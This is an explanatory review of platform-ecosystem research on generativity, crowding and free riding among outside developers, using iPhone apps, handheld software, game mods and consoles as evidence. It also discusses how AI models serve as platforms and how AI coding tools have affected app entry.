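# Generativity tension and value creation in platform ecosystems, and what it means for AI platforms

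## Platforms, outside developers and generativity

In economics and management research, a platform is a stable core product or service on which others build products that users combine with it. Examples include game consoles and smartphones with their operating systems. The platform owner is the firm that controls the core and sets the terms for building on it. Outside developers, usually called "complementors" in research papers, are the independent firms and individuals who build on the platform. A complement is anything they make that adds value to the platform, such as a game or an app. The owner, developers and users together form a platform ecosystem. Scholars of these ecosystems often return to the same tradeoff, in which an owner that lets outsiders in gains a variety of products it could not have made alone but gives up some control over what users will find.

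### Who gains what: the iPhone

Apple makes the iPhone and its operating system and sells the handset. Outside developers write most of the apps, and Apple seldom pays them for the work. According to Ghazawneh and Henfridsson (2012), in *Balancing platform control and external contribution in third-party development*, the developer gets a marketplace with far greater reach than it could find alone. The owner gets a wider range of products to offer customers, and can keep part of the revenue in return for distributing and supporting the apps. Users get a phone that does many things it could not do when new.

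Apple cut its standard share of sales in the European Union from 30 percent to 26 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Apple introduces App Store changes* (2026). Under the new terms, which took effect on October 1, the 26 percent rate applies to digital goods that users buy through Apple's own payment system, and most developers qualify for 15 percent (Apple, 2026). Apple also takes 5 percent of digital transactions in apps that users download from outside its store. A platform owner can therefore charge developers for using the platform itself as well as for selling through its store. Under Apple's *App Store Small Business Program*, developers who made no more than $1 million in the previous calendar year can also pay 15 percent.

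Developers have other ways to earn, and most of the money in the ecosystem never passes through Apple. Apple's *App Store ecosystem reaches record $1.4 trillion as developers continue to thrive* (2026) gives figures for 2025 from economists at the consultancy Analysis Group. Physical goods and services, such as groceries and travel, made up $1.1 trillion of the total, advertising inside apps $151 billion, and digital goods and services $149 billion. Developers paid no commission on more than 90 percent of the total. Apple has an interest in making the total look large and its fees look small, and a supermarket would probably have made some of its app sales without the app. Still, the breakdown shows why a developer might value having an app on the phone even if it never charges for the app.

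### The indirect network effect

Good complements attract users to a platform, and more users attract developers, who make more complements. Suppose, using invented figures, that a console game costs $2 million to make and sells for $50, of which the console maker keeps 30 percent. The developer receives $35 a copy and must sell about 57,000 copies to recover the cost. If one console owner in fifty buys the game, the developer breaks even only when about 2.9 million people own the console.

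Now let the number of players double. The same game earns twice as much. More importantly, an odder game that appeals to only one player in a hundred now pays its way too, so somebody makes it. People who like that kind of game, and who had no reason to buy the console before, buy one. The larger audience then makes still narrower games worth their cost. Economists call this loop an indirect network effect: more users attract more developers, whose products attract more users. It is indirect because one player gains from another's purchase only through the games which that purchase helps to pay for. (With a telephone the gain is direct, since each new subscriber is someone to call.)

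The loop can also run in reverse. Rysman (2009), in *The Economics of Two-Sided Markets*, gives the example of Sony's PlayStation, which neither players nor game developers will care about if the other group stays away. A new console starts with neither group, so console makers often write or subsidise the first games themselves, and they have often sold the machines at a loss in the early years. Clements and Ohashi (2005), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, estimated how players' purchases and the supply of games affected each other in the United States from 1994 to 2002. They found that introductory pricing works at the start of a console's life and that a wider range of games becomes more effective later. This fits the loop, because a wider range of games has little effect until there are players.

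The loop favours a platform owner only to the extent that complements stay exclusive to its platform. A developer is multihoming when it offers its product on several platforms at once. A studio that releases a game for both PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox spreads the fixed cost over two audiences, but must pay to make a second version. The game then gives buyers no reason to prefer either console, and each Xbox sold helps pay for games that PlayStation users will also enjoy. Platform owners usually respond with exclusivity contracts.

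### Boundary resources

Outside developers build on a platform's core through boundary resources, which are the tools, interfaces, documents and rules that govern and provide access to it. On a phone these include the software development kit (the package of programs for writing and testing apps), the application programming interfaces or APIs (the channels through which an app can use features such as the phone's location sensor), the developer contract and the store's review rules. Ghazawneh and Henfridsson, whose account of boundary resources is the standard one, argue that owners design them for two purposes that are in tension: "resourcing", which widens the range of things developers can make, and "securing", which increases the owner's control.

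Their case is the iPhone's first three years. When the phone went on sale in June 2007, Apple let outside developers reach it only through the Safari web browser. Many developers already knew browser technology, and Apple controlled Safari completely. About 1,000 web applications followed. But some developers wanted programs that ran on the phone itself, so they broke its protections ("jailbreaking") and set up unofficial installers. In less than a year, more than 1.6 million devices had reportedly been jailbroken. Apple then released a development kit in 2008, opened the App Store that July, and had its own staff review every app before sale. The store held 25,000 apps by early 2009 and 65,000 by that July. Over roughly the same months, the number of registered developers rose from 50,000 to 100,000.

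Apple tightened its control as the range of apps widened. In April 2010 Adobe was preparing a tool that would automatically turn programs written for its Flash software into iPhone apps, which would have made multihoming much cheaper. Apple rewrote its developer agreement to forbid apps that reached the phone's interfaces through such a translation layer.

Ghazawneh and Henfridsson conclude that an owner who attends only to resourcing, or only to securing, reaches a dead end. The evidence is thin for so general a claim, because it comes from public documents about one very successful platform, which they chose as an extreme case. The case is more useful for showing how resourcing and securing work. It also shows that refusing access may not keep outsiders out, since Apple's tightest policy led to the jailbreaks.

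### Generativity, from Zittrain to management research

The term "generativity" entered this literature from internet law. Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, defined it as a technology's "capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". The most important word here is "unprompted", which means that the technology's maker does not ask for the change and often could not have imagined it.

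Zittrain made generativity depend on four features:

- Leverage is how much effort a technology saves, and over how many tasks.
- Adaptability is how many uses it has, including uses that need some modification. A plowshare is very good for planting and nearly useless for anything else, while paper takes writing, wraps fish and folds into toys.
- Ease of mastery is how little skill people need to use and adapt it. An airplane does badly here.
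- Accessibility is how readily people can get hold of the technology and of the knowledge needed to control it. Price, regulation and secrecy all reduce it.

The personal computer did well on all four. It could load new software after leaving the factory, which made it adaptable. Its operating system handled routine work such as driving a printer, which gave programmers leverage and made programming easier to learn. Early manufacturers published the documentation that programmers needed and included programming languages with the machine, so a buyer with no connection to the manufacturer could write software for it.

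Zittrain also explained why a varied group of people might find products that a competent firm would miss. A firm usually gauges demand before it builds. But an office worker with an adding machine may not know to ask for a spreadsheet, and a firm that looks at adding machines may not see what else a spreadsheet could do. On a PC, a firm could still survey the market and write a program, but a customer could also commission one, and a hobbyist who wanted one could write it. Because there were several routes to a new product, its creation depended less on any one party's foresight.

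A machine open to anybody's code will also run malicious code, and Zittrain feared that users tired of security scares would switch to locked-down appliances.

The Internet Governance Project (2008), reviewing Zittrain's later book on generativity, called the definition "so fuzzy" that policy might have no definite target, and argued that generativity is an outcome rather than something engineers design into a system. The latter argument has some merit. Cennamo and Santaló point out in *The Power of Generativity in Platform Systems* that Nokia and BlackBerry phones also had application markets, run by telecom operators, but these produced few compelling applications. An owner can therefore supply the conditions for generativity without achieving it. The objection applies less to the four features themselves, because one can assess them before anyone has built anything.

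Management scholars adopted the term generativity but narrowed it. Cennamo and Santaló (2019), in *Generativity Tension and Value Creation in Platform Ecosystems*, define it as "the ecosystem's capacity to foster complementary innovation from autonomous, heterogeneous firms". Zittrain had treated generativity as a property of a technology, but here it belongs to a group of firms around a product. This definition excludes hobbyists, because the contributors are companies, and it excludes jailbreaks and free programs, because it covers only changes that make the platform more useful to its customers. The narrower definition gave researchers something they could count, such as new games on a console. Some later work has broadened it again. *Firms, Markets, and Platform Ecosystems*, a paper for a research seminar in Rotterdam, restores the "unforeseen variety of output" and the large, diverse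 set of contributors, and treats generativity as the main principle by which ecosystems organise work. The usual working sense lies between Zittrain's and the narrowest one, and refers to a platform's capacity to draw new and unforeseen contributions from many independent developers.

### New products or new contributors

Even with that definition, researchers look for generativity in two places. In *Extended Generativity Theory on Digital Platforms*, Fürstenau, Baiyere and colleagues (2023) call these approaches the product view and the social interaction view.

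In the product view, a platform is generative when new kinds of components expand what the product is. The iPhone began as a phone with an operating system. Once developers added games and social media apps, it also became a gaming device and a social media tool.

The social interaction view focuses on people. New contributors arrive with expectations that clash with the owner's or with one another's, and they settle the clash by building something. The jailbreaks of 2007 fit this description well. Developers and users expected to run their own programs, Apple expected them to use the browser, and the dispute led to the development kit. The number of contributors and the variety of products can grow separately. A hundred newcomers may all make the same sort of puzzle game, and a single veteran studio may invent a genre.

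Fürstenau and colleagues measured both kinds of generativity from 2013 to 2020 on six e-commerce platforms, including eBay, Zalando and Rakuten, that had published some of their software for outsiders to copy and change. For the product view, they tracked software components in 22 categories, and for the social view, they counted the copies that outside programmers were actively maintaining. Both kinds of generativity generally went with growth in the number of visitors. More visitors also led to more kinds of component, and influence in both directions is what one would expect from the indirect network effect. Growth tended to stabilize the group of contributors rather than enlarge it without limit. Shoppers hardly notice this sort of software, so the sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to games or apps.

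### Two meanings of "open"

A platform is more open when its owner puts fewer restrictions on using, building on or changing it. *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010), a study of 21 handheld computing systems, separates two decisions about openness. An owner can grant access, letting outsiders build complements around a core that the owner still controls. Or it can give up control over the core itself, letting others change it or help decide its future.

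A platform can be generative without letting outsiders alter its code. Zittrain counted Microsoft Windows, whose code outsiders could not change, as highly generative because its interfaces let programmers rework nearly any part of what a PC did. Looser control can make it harder for a platform's owner to profit. The open design of IBM's personal computer let any manufacturer build compatible machines, and IBM, unable to hold on to the profits, eventually sold the business to Lenovo. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) argue in *Opening Platforms* that platforms tend over time towards a mixture, in which a few firms control the technology and many share the work of serving users.

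### The generativity tension

The variety that makes a platform valuable comes from outside developers, who each decide how much effort to put into their products. Their many independent contributions add value, but they can also bring uneven quality and weaken incentives to invest. Cennamo and Santaló named this conflict the generativity tension in their study of video game consoles. When a rival copies a game and the two split its buyers, each needs twice the audience to recover its costs, and a cheap imitation may become the safer investment. Developers also share the platform's reputation, so a poor product benefits from users' trust in the whole system and reduces that trust for everyone else.

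### Where AI models fit

An AI model becomes a platform when outsiders can build products on it. The three common arrangements differ in what the developer receives and what the owner can later take back.

The first is a model behind an API. The model runs on its owner's computers, and a developer pays to send it requests from a program. A firm might use one to build a tool for checking contracts. The firm doesn't control the model, and the owner can change the price, replace the model or close the firm's account. The indirect network effect is also weaker than on a phone, because the lawyers who use the tool may not know which model is behind it, and they don't choose a model because of the other tools built on it. The developer can often multihome easily by sending some requests to a competitor's model.

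An assistant that accepts add-ons is much more like the iPhone. People come to the owner's product, such as a chatbot, and outside developers supply connectors that let it search a company's files or book a table. The users are the owner's customers, and the owner can screen add-ons and decide which ones they see. More add-ons make the assistant more useful, which can attract more users, and a larger audience makes add-ons more worth building.

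With open weights, the owner publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that others can run the model on their own machines and modify it. This gives developers control over their copy, not just access to the model. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, although a licence may restrict its use. The owner still controls the development of later models, because it usually holds back the training data and always decides whether to release a successor.

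One product can occupy several of these positions. Apple lets app developers use the language model on its phones for free, so the model is a boundary resource of an older platform whose store Apple already controls. A chatbot's iPhone app is a complement to Apple's platform, and if it accepts add-ons, it is also a platform itself. Its owner then sets terms for add-on developers while having to accept Apple's.

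## What more developers do to variety and effort

On any of these platforms, from a phone to a chatbot that accepts add-ons, the generativity tension starts when one more developer joins. If someone has already written a good chess program for a pocket computer, a new developer on that machine can change the range of software available, the number of people who own the machine, and the chess author's share of what owners spend.

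Suppose the newcomer writes a drug reference for doctors. The range of programs widens and some doctors buy the machine. A few of them also play chess, so the chess author gains a little. A second chess program would widen the range much less, sell few extra machines, and take customers from the first. When similar products multiply, developers lose sales and have less reason to invest, an effect called crowding.

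Crowding can reduce developers' effort as well as their sales. Suppose an improved version of the chess program takes $6,000 worth of its author's time and would bring in 1,000 sales at $10 each, so the author does the work. If the drug reference adds 2 percent to the number of machines in use, the new version earns $10,200 instead of $10,000, and the author has slightly more reason to write it. If a rival chess program takes half the buyers, the new version earns $5,000, less than the author's time is worth, so the author waits until the audience has grown. A newcomer therefore tends to help many developers slightly while doing much more harm to a few.

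Theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Competition might spur the chess author to release a better version sooner to keep customers. Boudreau (2012), in *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom*, gave reasons to expect either outcome. The space of possible software is so large that developers need not compete directly, and most of them know one field better than others. But copyright protects a program's code much more easily than its look or function, so once an idea has sold well, a rival can rework it with the same tools and offer it in the same store.

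### Handheld software, 1999 to 2004

Boudreau studied the question using sales records from Handango, an online store that handled roughly half of the trade in software for the pocket computers that preceded smartphones. The records run from November 1999 to December 2004. After he removed hardware, music, e-books and similar items, they covered 28,960 titles from 5,973 developers on eight platforms, with Palm, Microsoft and Symbian making up about 90 percent of the observations. Most developers were individuals or small groups, and fewer than 1 percent worked on more than one platform.

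Simply comparing platforms with many and few developers would be misleading, because a promising machine attracts more developers and also more effort from each of them. Boudreau needed changes in the number of developers that were unrelated to the prospects of handheld computers, so he used changes in the American job market for programmers. People moved into handheld software when other software work was scarce and left when it picked up. An extra 1,000 software jobs in the United States was associated with 0.65 fewer developers on each handheld platform, and a rise of $1,000 in average pay with 9.1 fewer. Handheld software was less than 1 percent of the information technology sector, so it could hardly have affected the wider job market. This method, called instrumental variables, estimates an effect using only the part of a change that some outside force explains.

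The method assumes that the job market affected existing handheld developers only by changing how many rivals they had, which is open to some doubt. A chess author who has just lost a day job may have more hours for the chess program just as other laid-off programmers enter the market, which would make crowding look milder than it was. A long search for work would take hours away from the program and make crowding look worse than it was.

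**Variety.** Each added developer raised Boudreau's count of varieties by about 1.5. He counted one variety for each genre in which a developer sold something, then summed these over all the developers on a platform. A developer with six games and one medical program therefore counts as two varieties. He reports that counting titles gives similar results. Simpler versions of the estimate came out between 1.7 and 1.8, but he preferred 1.5 because whatever draws developers to a platform may also lead them to release more.

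Variety rose almost linearly with the number of developers, so the thousandth developer added about as much as the hundredth. Part of this follows from the measure, since every developer counted has at least one genre and two almost identical calculators count as two varieties. The more informative result is that existing developers hardly changed their range as others arrived, keeping to one or two genres each. Boudreau took this as a sign of specialised skill. It means that a platform owner who wanted more variety had to bring in more developers.

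Boudreau judged developers' effort by the time between successive versions of a title, which averaged 6.1 months. His coefficients are in months per added developer, so a positive number means that each new developer made existing ones slower to release their next version.

| Where the new developer works | Estimate across different titles | Estimate following the same titles over time |
|---|---|---|
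| Same genre | 1.24 months longer (over five weeks) | 0.68 months longer (about three weeks) |
| Another genre | 0.09 months shorter (nearly three days) | 0.03 months shorter (about a day, and statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Anywhere on the platform | no estimate | 0.04 months longer (a little over a day) |

The estimates in the right-hand column use title fixed effects, which compare each title only with itself at other times. This removes lasting differences in quality between titles and in diligence between developers, and Boudreau trusted these estimates more. Their signs match the chess example. New versions came more slowly as similar products arrived and, if anything, slightly faster as different ones did. Prices or sales volumes also fell when close substitutes arrived and rose when developers of other kinds of software joined.

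The overall slowdown depends on which genres newcomers join. If one in ten joins a given developer's genre, the same-title estimates combine to 0.1 × 0.68 − 0.9 × 0.03, or about 0.04 months, which matches the slowdown Boudreau found for the platform as a whole. If only about one in twenty-four did, the speedup from newcomers in other genres would cancel the slowdown from those in the same genre. Handango sorted its software into eight named genres, so an even spread would have put one in eight newcomers into each. By this arithmetic, a platform whose developers spread across hundreds of distinct uses could avoid the slowdown, but the 0.03 is so uncertain that the break-even point is only a rough guide.

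I would not take the size of the same-genre estimate literally either.

The estimates imply that ten newcomers would more than double the average gap between versions, yet platforms in this period gained developers by the hundred. The estimates describe small changes on platforms that were already crowded, with about 860 developers on average, and their direction is more reliable than their size. Boudreau warned that a new platform with few developers might see only gains from adding more. His earlier working paper on mobile software, *Too Many Complementors* (Boudreau, 2007), put the turning point at several hundred firms, beyond which further entry reduced the rate of new development.

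The time between versions is also an imperfect measure of effort. A developer who faces new rivals might save up changes for one larger release, which would look like less effort in these data. Boudreau could not observe how long anyone worked on a first version, so the slowdown applies to updates, not new products. Almost half of the titles had no genre label, so he left them out of his counts of rivals in each genre.

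Genre is a coarse guide to which products compete, so Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Choosing Product Space*, grouped apps by the wording of their descriptions. They used 15,743 apps from Apple's store and 29,546 from Google's between 2014 and 2021. Apps that closely resembled the most popular apps in their group had fewer downloads, while apps that resembled the average rival had more. This suggests that crowding hurts apps mainly when they are too similar to a hit. However, developers choose their niches, and Jamison and Yu had no equivalent of Boudreau's job-market shifts, so strong demand in their niches may explain much of the benefit of resembling ordinary rivals.

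### Weaker incentives or weaker entrants?

Newcomers do not seem to have made up for slower updates with better software. Boudreau grouped developers by the year they joined and compared the monthly sales of their titles. Each year's entrants sold less than those before them, and the decline became clearer once he allowed for differences between platforms, genres and periods.

The usual case for letting everybody in rests on a few great successes, which an average can hide, so Boudreau looked at the top of each group. A late entrant's title that outsold 95 percent of its group sold only about as well as the average title from early entrants, and one that outsold 99 percent did not do much better. On the three largest platforms, no title from a late entrant reached the top 100.

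Weak newcomers can't explain the slowdown in updates, because the same-title estimates compare existing products with themselves. The slowdown is therefore evidence about incentives. The decline in sales among later entrants is harder to interpret. Boudreau attributed it to sorting, in which developers with the most compelling software join early. But sales would also have fallen if equally able newcomers had put less work into products for a crowded market, if early arrivals had taken the best ideas, or if buyers had not come across the newer titles.

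These explanations are also hard to tell apart. Boudreau quotes an iPhone developer, Kostas Eleftheriou, who advised others in 2010 against spending three months on an app because "you might make something very good, but it might not get noticed". A skilled developer who follows that advice will release a less ambitious app and will look like a weak entrant in the sales figures.

AI tools that write code have since made it much easier to enter the market, which raises the same question on a larger scale. Citing the research firm Sensor Tower, Tilley (2026) reported that the number of new apps in Apple's store each year fell 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30 percent in 2025 to nearly 600,000. The number for the first quarter of 2026 was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) reported almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026 and said most appeared to be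 low in quality.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether people used the new software. They tracked Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, a software download site. New applications had broadly increased since mid-2025, most sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had yet to find them. The same ambiguity appears in Boudreau's cohorts.

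*Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) compares ventures whose products were more and less exposed to AI coding tools. The tools led to more and faster first launches, but economically viable entry rose only where they assisted development, not where they could do all of it. If poor visibility were the only problem, it would probably hold back both groups. But products that a tool can build unaided are also the easiest for rivals to copy, so crowding may explain some of the difference.

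### Contributors who work for nothing

Boudreau's developers sold their products, so a larger audience meant more money. Many platform contributors earn nothing, so it is less obvious why they would do more when the audience grows. Boudreau and Jeppesen (2015) studied this in *Unpaid Crowd Complementors*, using "mods", new games that enthusiasts build on the engine of an existing commercial game. Counter-Strike, for example, began as a mod of Half-Life. Licences barred the enthusiasts from charging for mods.

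The data covered 3,049 mods and all 85 online shooting-game platforms that a British tracking firm followed between February 2002 and June 2004. For each platform and month, Boudreau and Jeppesen recorded the number of new mods, the minutes people spent playing mods, and the number of mods released so far. They used this last figure to approximate the number of contributors, because most people made only one mod. To isolate cause, they again relied on outside forces. The spread of broadband in the United States, Britain and Germany increased the time people spent playing online but had little effect on writing mods, which people mostly did offline. The number of new American computer science graduates changed the supply of people able to write mods.

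They reported the results as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 percent change in another:

- When playing time rose by 1 percent, the number of new mods rose by 0.27 percent.
- When the number of contributors rose by 1 percent, playing time rose by 0.09 percent.
- When the number of contributors rose by 1 percent, the number of new mods also fell by 0.06 percent directly, as contributors competed for attention.

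One percent more contributors bring 0.09 percent more play, which in turn brings about 0.024 percent (0.27 × 0.09) more new mods. This indirect network effect is smaller than the direct loss of 0.06 percent, and Boudreau and Jeppesen put the net effect at about −0.03 percent, which is practically zero. The direct loss was only weakly significant in their main estimate, though it held up when they analyzed popular and unpopular games separately. Even without that loss, the indirect effect would have been far too weak to sustain growth on its own.

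The mods still had value. Players responded to them, and the catalogue kept growing as long as enthusiasts kept joining. But its growth lacked the acceleration that occurs when each batch of contributors makes the next one larger.

In a simple comparison, platforms with more contributors also had more new mods, as the network-effect story predicts. Boudreau and Jeppesen called this apparent effect a mirage, because the association vanished when they compared each platform with itself over time. The association appeared across platforms because an attractive game draws both players and mod-makers.

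Contributors' motives help explain the weak response. In interviews, they talked about fun, learning and artistic expression, which don't depend much on the size of the audience. Reputation does, and a co-creator of one Half-Life mod said that the work was about "seeing your creation's name in lights". But when there are more contributors, more people are also competing for the same attention.

Boudreau and Jeppesen suggested that unpaid contributors may be most useful at launch, when paid developers stay away, because people who don't need a large audience will build for a platform with hardly any users. YouTube and the iPhone both began with unpaid contributors and brought in payment later. Boudreau and Jeppesen also expected shared projects such as Wikipedia to fare better, since contributors add to one work instead of competing with separate ones, but did not test this.

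### Does openness bring unbounded growth?

Much of the research on generativity describes it as a source of unbounded growth. Fürstenau and colleagues tested that assumption on their six e-commerce platforms. They used panel vector autoregression to predict visitor numbers, the range of software components and the activity of outsiders, each from the past five months' values of all three.

They found that past growth in visitors helped to predict later changes in both the range of components and the activity of outsiders, at the 5 percent significance level or better. A wider range of components helped to predict more visitors only at the 10 percent level. Contrary to the usual view, growth therefore seems to bring generativity at least as much as generativity brings growth. One plausible reason is that the owner's programmers learn from new users what the platform lacks. However, this kind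 of test shows only that one thing helps to forecast another, not that it causes it, and the estimated effects switched between positive and negative from month to month.

Fürstenau and colleagues offered two explanations for why the number of outside contributors levelled off as visitors increased. One is that as a platform matures, its contributors and its owner settle their main disagreements about what the software should do, so outsiders have less left to fix. The other is that only so many programmers care about a given platform or its technology, and most of them eventually join. The evidence for the levelling off is slight, since the platforms averaged fewer than two actively maintained copies a month, and Otto, a German retailer, had about one every three months. If the finding holds, the number of contributors can stop growing even without crowding, since the contributors on these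 platforms were not competing with each other for customers.

These studies support only part of the claim of unbounded growth. Variety keeps rising with the number of developers, and Boudreau found no sign of it tapering off. But the effort each developer puts into a product does not keep rising, and on a crowded platform it can fall. Growth also does not reliably sustain itself, because additional users may not attract enough new developers. A platform owner can therefore expect more products from more developers, but it will need some continuing reason for new developers to join.

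These studies measured how many people contributed, not openness directly, and an owner who opens a platform may still attract nobody. If the pool of capable people limits how many contribute, as Fürstenau and colleagues suggest, AI coding tools should raise that limit by letting people with little training build software. Demirer and colleagues found flat usage alongside a surge in new apps, which suggests that users' attention may then become the tighter limit.

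## Free riding on a platform's shared reputation

Crowding harms developers whose products resemble the newcomers' products, so on Boudreau's evidence a drug reference posed little threat to the chess author. Free riding can also affect developers whose products are different. A studio that makes racing games can gain from another studio's good quiz game, and lose from a bad one, because each game also shapes buyers' opinion of the console.

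Cennamo and Santaló built their 2019 argument on users' overall opinion of a platform, which they call its system reputation. Someone who enjoys the first three games on a new console is more willing to buy a fourth from an unfamiliar studio, and may recommend the console to friends. The first three studios earned that trust, but the fourth also benefits from it. If the fourth game is poor, its buyers will be warier next time, and most of the resulting harm falls on other studios.

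The argument borrows from collective action theory, the study of when people will contribute to something that benefits their whole group. Mancur Olson set out the basic problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which *Generativity Tension and Value Creation in Platform Ecosystems* cites. If members enjoy a benefit whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to let others do the work. This incentive usually grows with the size of the group, because each member keeps a smaller share of the value they add. On a platform, free riding means gaining from the system's reputation, or from other developers' ideas, without investing in matching quality.

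### Why more developers can raise or lower quality

Having more developers on a platform can encourage each of them to invest. A studio that needs two years to make a game must guess how many people will own the console by then. If many other studios are releasing games for it, the market is probably growing, and the studio can invest more money and time in its own game with some confidence. Cennamo and Santaló call this the spillover effect.

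Free riding can take the form of skimping or copying. A developer who skimps relies on the platform's good name to sell a mediocre product. In *Pins on the Map*, a review of 68 papers on generativity, Pauli (2021) explains that an individual developer can "get away" with a worse product when the platform already has many good ones. A developer who copies mimics an existing product and earns about as much with less effort. Copying takes sales from a particular rival, so it overlaps with crowding, while skimping slightly harms everyone on the platform, including developers in unrelated genres.

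The two effects work in opposite directions, so the argument depends on which is larger. On a young platform, each new developer gives a studio new information about the size of the market. Later, most of the likely buyers already own the machine, and a studio learns little from fifty more games. By then there are also more good games to copy and a better reputation to free ride on. Cennamo and Santaló therefore expected free riding to become the larger effect as a platform matures.

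They expected the same when rival platforms compete harder. A rival console takes some of the buyers whom a good game would otherwise bring in, which leaves less for the developers to share. A bad reputation does more harm when players can easily buy another console. That might make developers more eager to protect the platform's reputation, but each one bears only a small part of the extra harm.

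### An illustration

In a hypothetical example, making a game well instead of passably costs a developer 10. The developer privately gains 4 from the game's better reviews and sales. The good game also improves the platform's reputation, and all its developers share the resulting gain equally.

The shared gain on a mature platform is fixed at 30, however many developers there are, but on a young platform it grows by 10 with each new developer, because each one helps the market grow.

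| | Mature, 3 developers | Mature, 10 developers | Young, 3 developers | Young, 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gain from one good game | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Each developer's share | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Share plus private gain of 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Worth paying 10 for quality? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

On the mature platform with ten developers, a good game is worth 34 to the group and costs only 10 to make, yet nobody makes one. If all ten invested, each would collect 3 from every good game and another 4 from its own, for a net gain of 24 after paying the 10. But a developer that didn't invest while the other nine did would collect 27 and pay nothing. All ten have the same incentive not to invest, and if none of them does, nobody gains anything.

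On the mature platform, developers no longer gain from investing in quality once there are five of them, because each one's share of the shared gain is then 6 and the total gain of 10 only just covers the cost. On the young platform, they keep investing because the shared gain grows with the number of people sharing it. It doesn't have to grow in full proportion. The cost of quality exceeds the private gain by 6, so developers go on investing as long as each newcomer adds at least 6 to the shared gain. If newcomers add less than that, a large enough crowd will eventually stop investing. In the theory, maturity matters because it reduces how much each newcomer adds.

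Competition from a rival console could weaken or strengthen developers' incentive to invest in quality. If the rival took a third of the shared gain, leaving 20, each developer in a group of four would get 9 from quality instead of 11.5, and would stop investing. If rivalry instead made a good reputation twice as valuable, raising the shared gain to 60, as many as nine developers would keep investing.

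A developer's private gain from making a good game matters at least as much as the number of developers. If that gain rose from 4 to 11, a developer would make good games even among thousands of others, and this kind of free riding would disappear. Anything that helps buyers recognise one developer's quality, such as trustworthy reviews or a famous name, should raise the private gain.

Equal shares are also unrealistic. A publisher that makes 40 percent of a platform's sales might collect 12 of the 30, plus its private gain of 4, for a total of 16. It would therefore invest, while smaller publishers free rode on its work. The platform owner has a larger stake than any publisher because it gains from every sale on the platform. Owners therefore have reason to make some good games themselves, even after they no longer need them to attract the first players.

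### The console study

Cennamo and Santaló tested the theory with data on new console games in the American market over time. According to Pauli, they measured generativity by the number and diversity of games launched on a console each month. They then asked how generativity affected users' satisfaction, and whether the effect changed with the console's age and with competition from other consoles.

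Early in a console's life, higher generativity went with greater user satisfaction. On mature consoles it could lower satisfaction, especially when competition with other systems was intense. Satisfaction also varied more, and developers put less effort into creating games and less money into marketing them.

The results for effort and marketing are important because satisfaction alone can't show why players were disappointed. Developers may have been lazy, or they may have worked hard on games that had become harder to tell apart. If development effort fell as well, incentives are a more likely cause. The wider spread in satisfaction is weaker evidence. It could arise because some developers skimp and others don't, but a more diverse catalogue would probably produce it too, since unusual games tend to delight some players and annoy others.

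Cennamo and Santaló also estimated that free riding causes an average loss of about $36.5 million in total revenue for first-rate games and a drop of about 3.3 percent in the console's market share. At $50 a copy, $36.5 million is the revenue from 730,000 sales. A console with 40 percent of the market would fall to about 38.7 percent if the drop is proportional, or to 36.7 percent if it is in percentage points.

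The revenue loss fits the theory well, because it falls on the developers who did not free ride. A studio with an excellent game needs buyers who trust the console enough to pay full price, so it has the most to lose when other developers weaken that trust. Developers who expect such losses have less reason to invest in excellent games, so the quality of later games can fall too.

A count of launches is an imperfect measure of generativity. Zittrain's definition requires contributions that nobody prompted, but a count includes the fifteenth football game along with the first game of a new kind. Pauli points out that researchers can only measure generativity through such proxies, and nearly always after the fact. The number of games can also rise without their diversity rising. A busy month on a console may bring mostly games in genres that are already full, so some of what looks like free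 riding on the console's reputation may be ordinary crowding within genres.

### Copying the owner's hits

*Value Co-Creation and Capture in the Creative Industry* (Cennamo, Gu and Zhu, 2016), a preliminary working paper, looked more directly at how developers free ride by examining what independent studios did after the console's owner released hit games in a genre. Such a hit shows that players want that kind of game, attracts more of them to the console, and sets a standard that others can imitate. Because a game earns most of its money in its first few months, a studio can wait for the hit to fade and then release something similar.

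They used monthly US sales data from the market research firm NPD, covering 5,865 games on 14 consoles from January 1995 to June 2008. A hit was a game in the top 10 percent of unit sales on its console. They approximated the effort behind each game by its number of programmers and measured its quality by critics' assessments on the games website MobyGames. Their estimates controlled for lasting differences between studios, consoles and genres, as well as for year and season.

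When the owner released more hits in a genre, independent studios shifted more of their releases into that genre. They also used smaller teams, and their games received lower ratings. Neither the prices of these games nor their sales relative to the number of console owners changed significantly. The studios spent less on each game and sold about as many copies, which is close to a definition of free riding and suggests that buyers did little to punish lower quality.

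But when the owner released its own games in a genre very often, studios began to move to other genres, evidently because the owner's hits helped imitators only while they left some of the market free. Cennamo and colleagues counted these releases as very frequent if a console's average number in the genre over the past 12 months was in the top quarter for all consoles.

This working paper is better evidence of copying than of free riding on a shared reputation, because the studios were following particular hits in a particular genre. Its main weakness is that changes in a genre's popularity could explain the results. If shooting games become popular, the platform owner will probably release a few big ones while independent studios rush out cheap ones, even if neither is responding to the other. Controlling for lasting differences between genres doesn't rule this out, because fashions are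 temporary. Smaller teams could also mean that the techniques for a kind of game had become familiar, so fewer programmers could do the same work.

### Atari's crash and the clones of Threes

The best-known story about low-quality complements is the collapse of the American home video game market in 1983 and 1984. Atari had sold its main console since 1977 and had a very large audience. Outside firms could make cartridges for the console without Atari's approval. Cennamo and Santaló blame the crash on a flood of low-quality games from developers attracted by that audience. A large audience normally encourages developers to invest, but it can also tempt them to sell poor imitations of better products to people who can't yet tell the difference.

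The economist George Akerlof described a similar decline in a 1970 article on the market for used cars, which Cennamo and Santaló also cite. If buyers cannot distinguish good products from bad ones, they will pay only what an average one is worth. That price is too low for sellers of the best products, who withdraw, and average quality falls further. A parent choosing between two unfamiliar cartridges in a shop was in much the same position.

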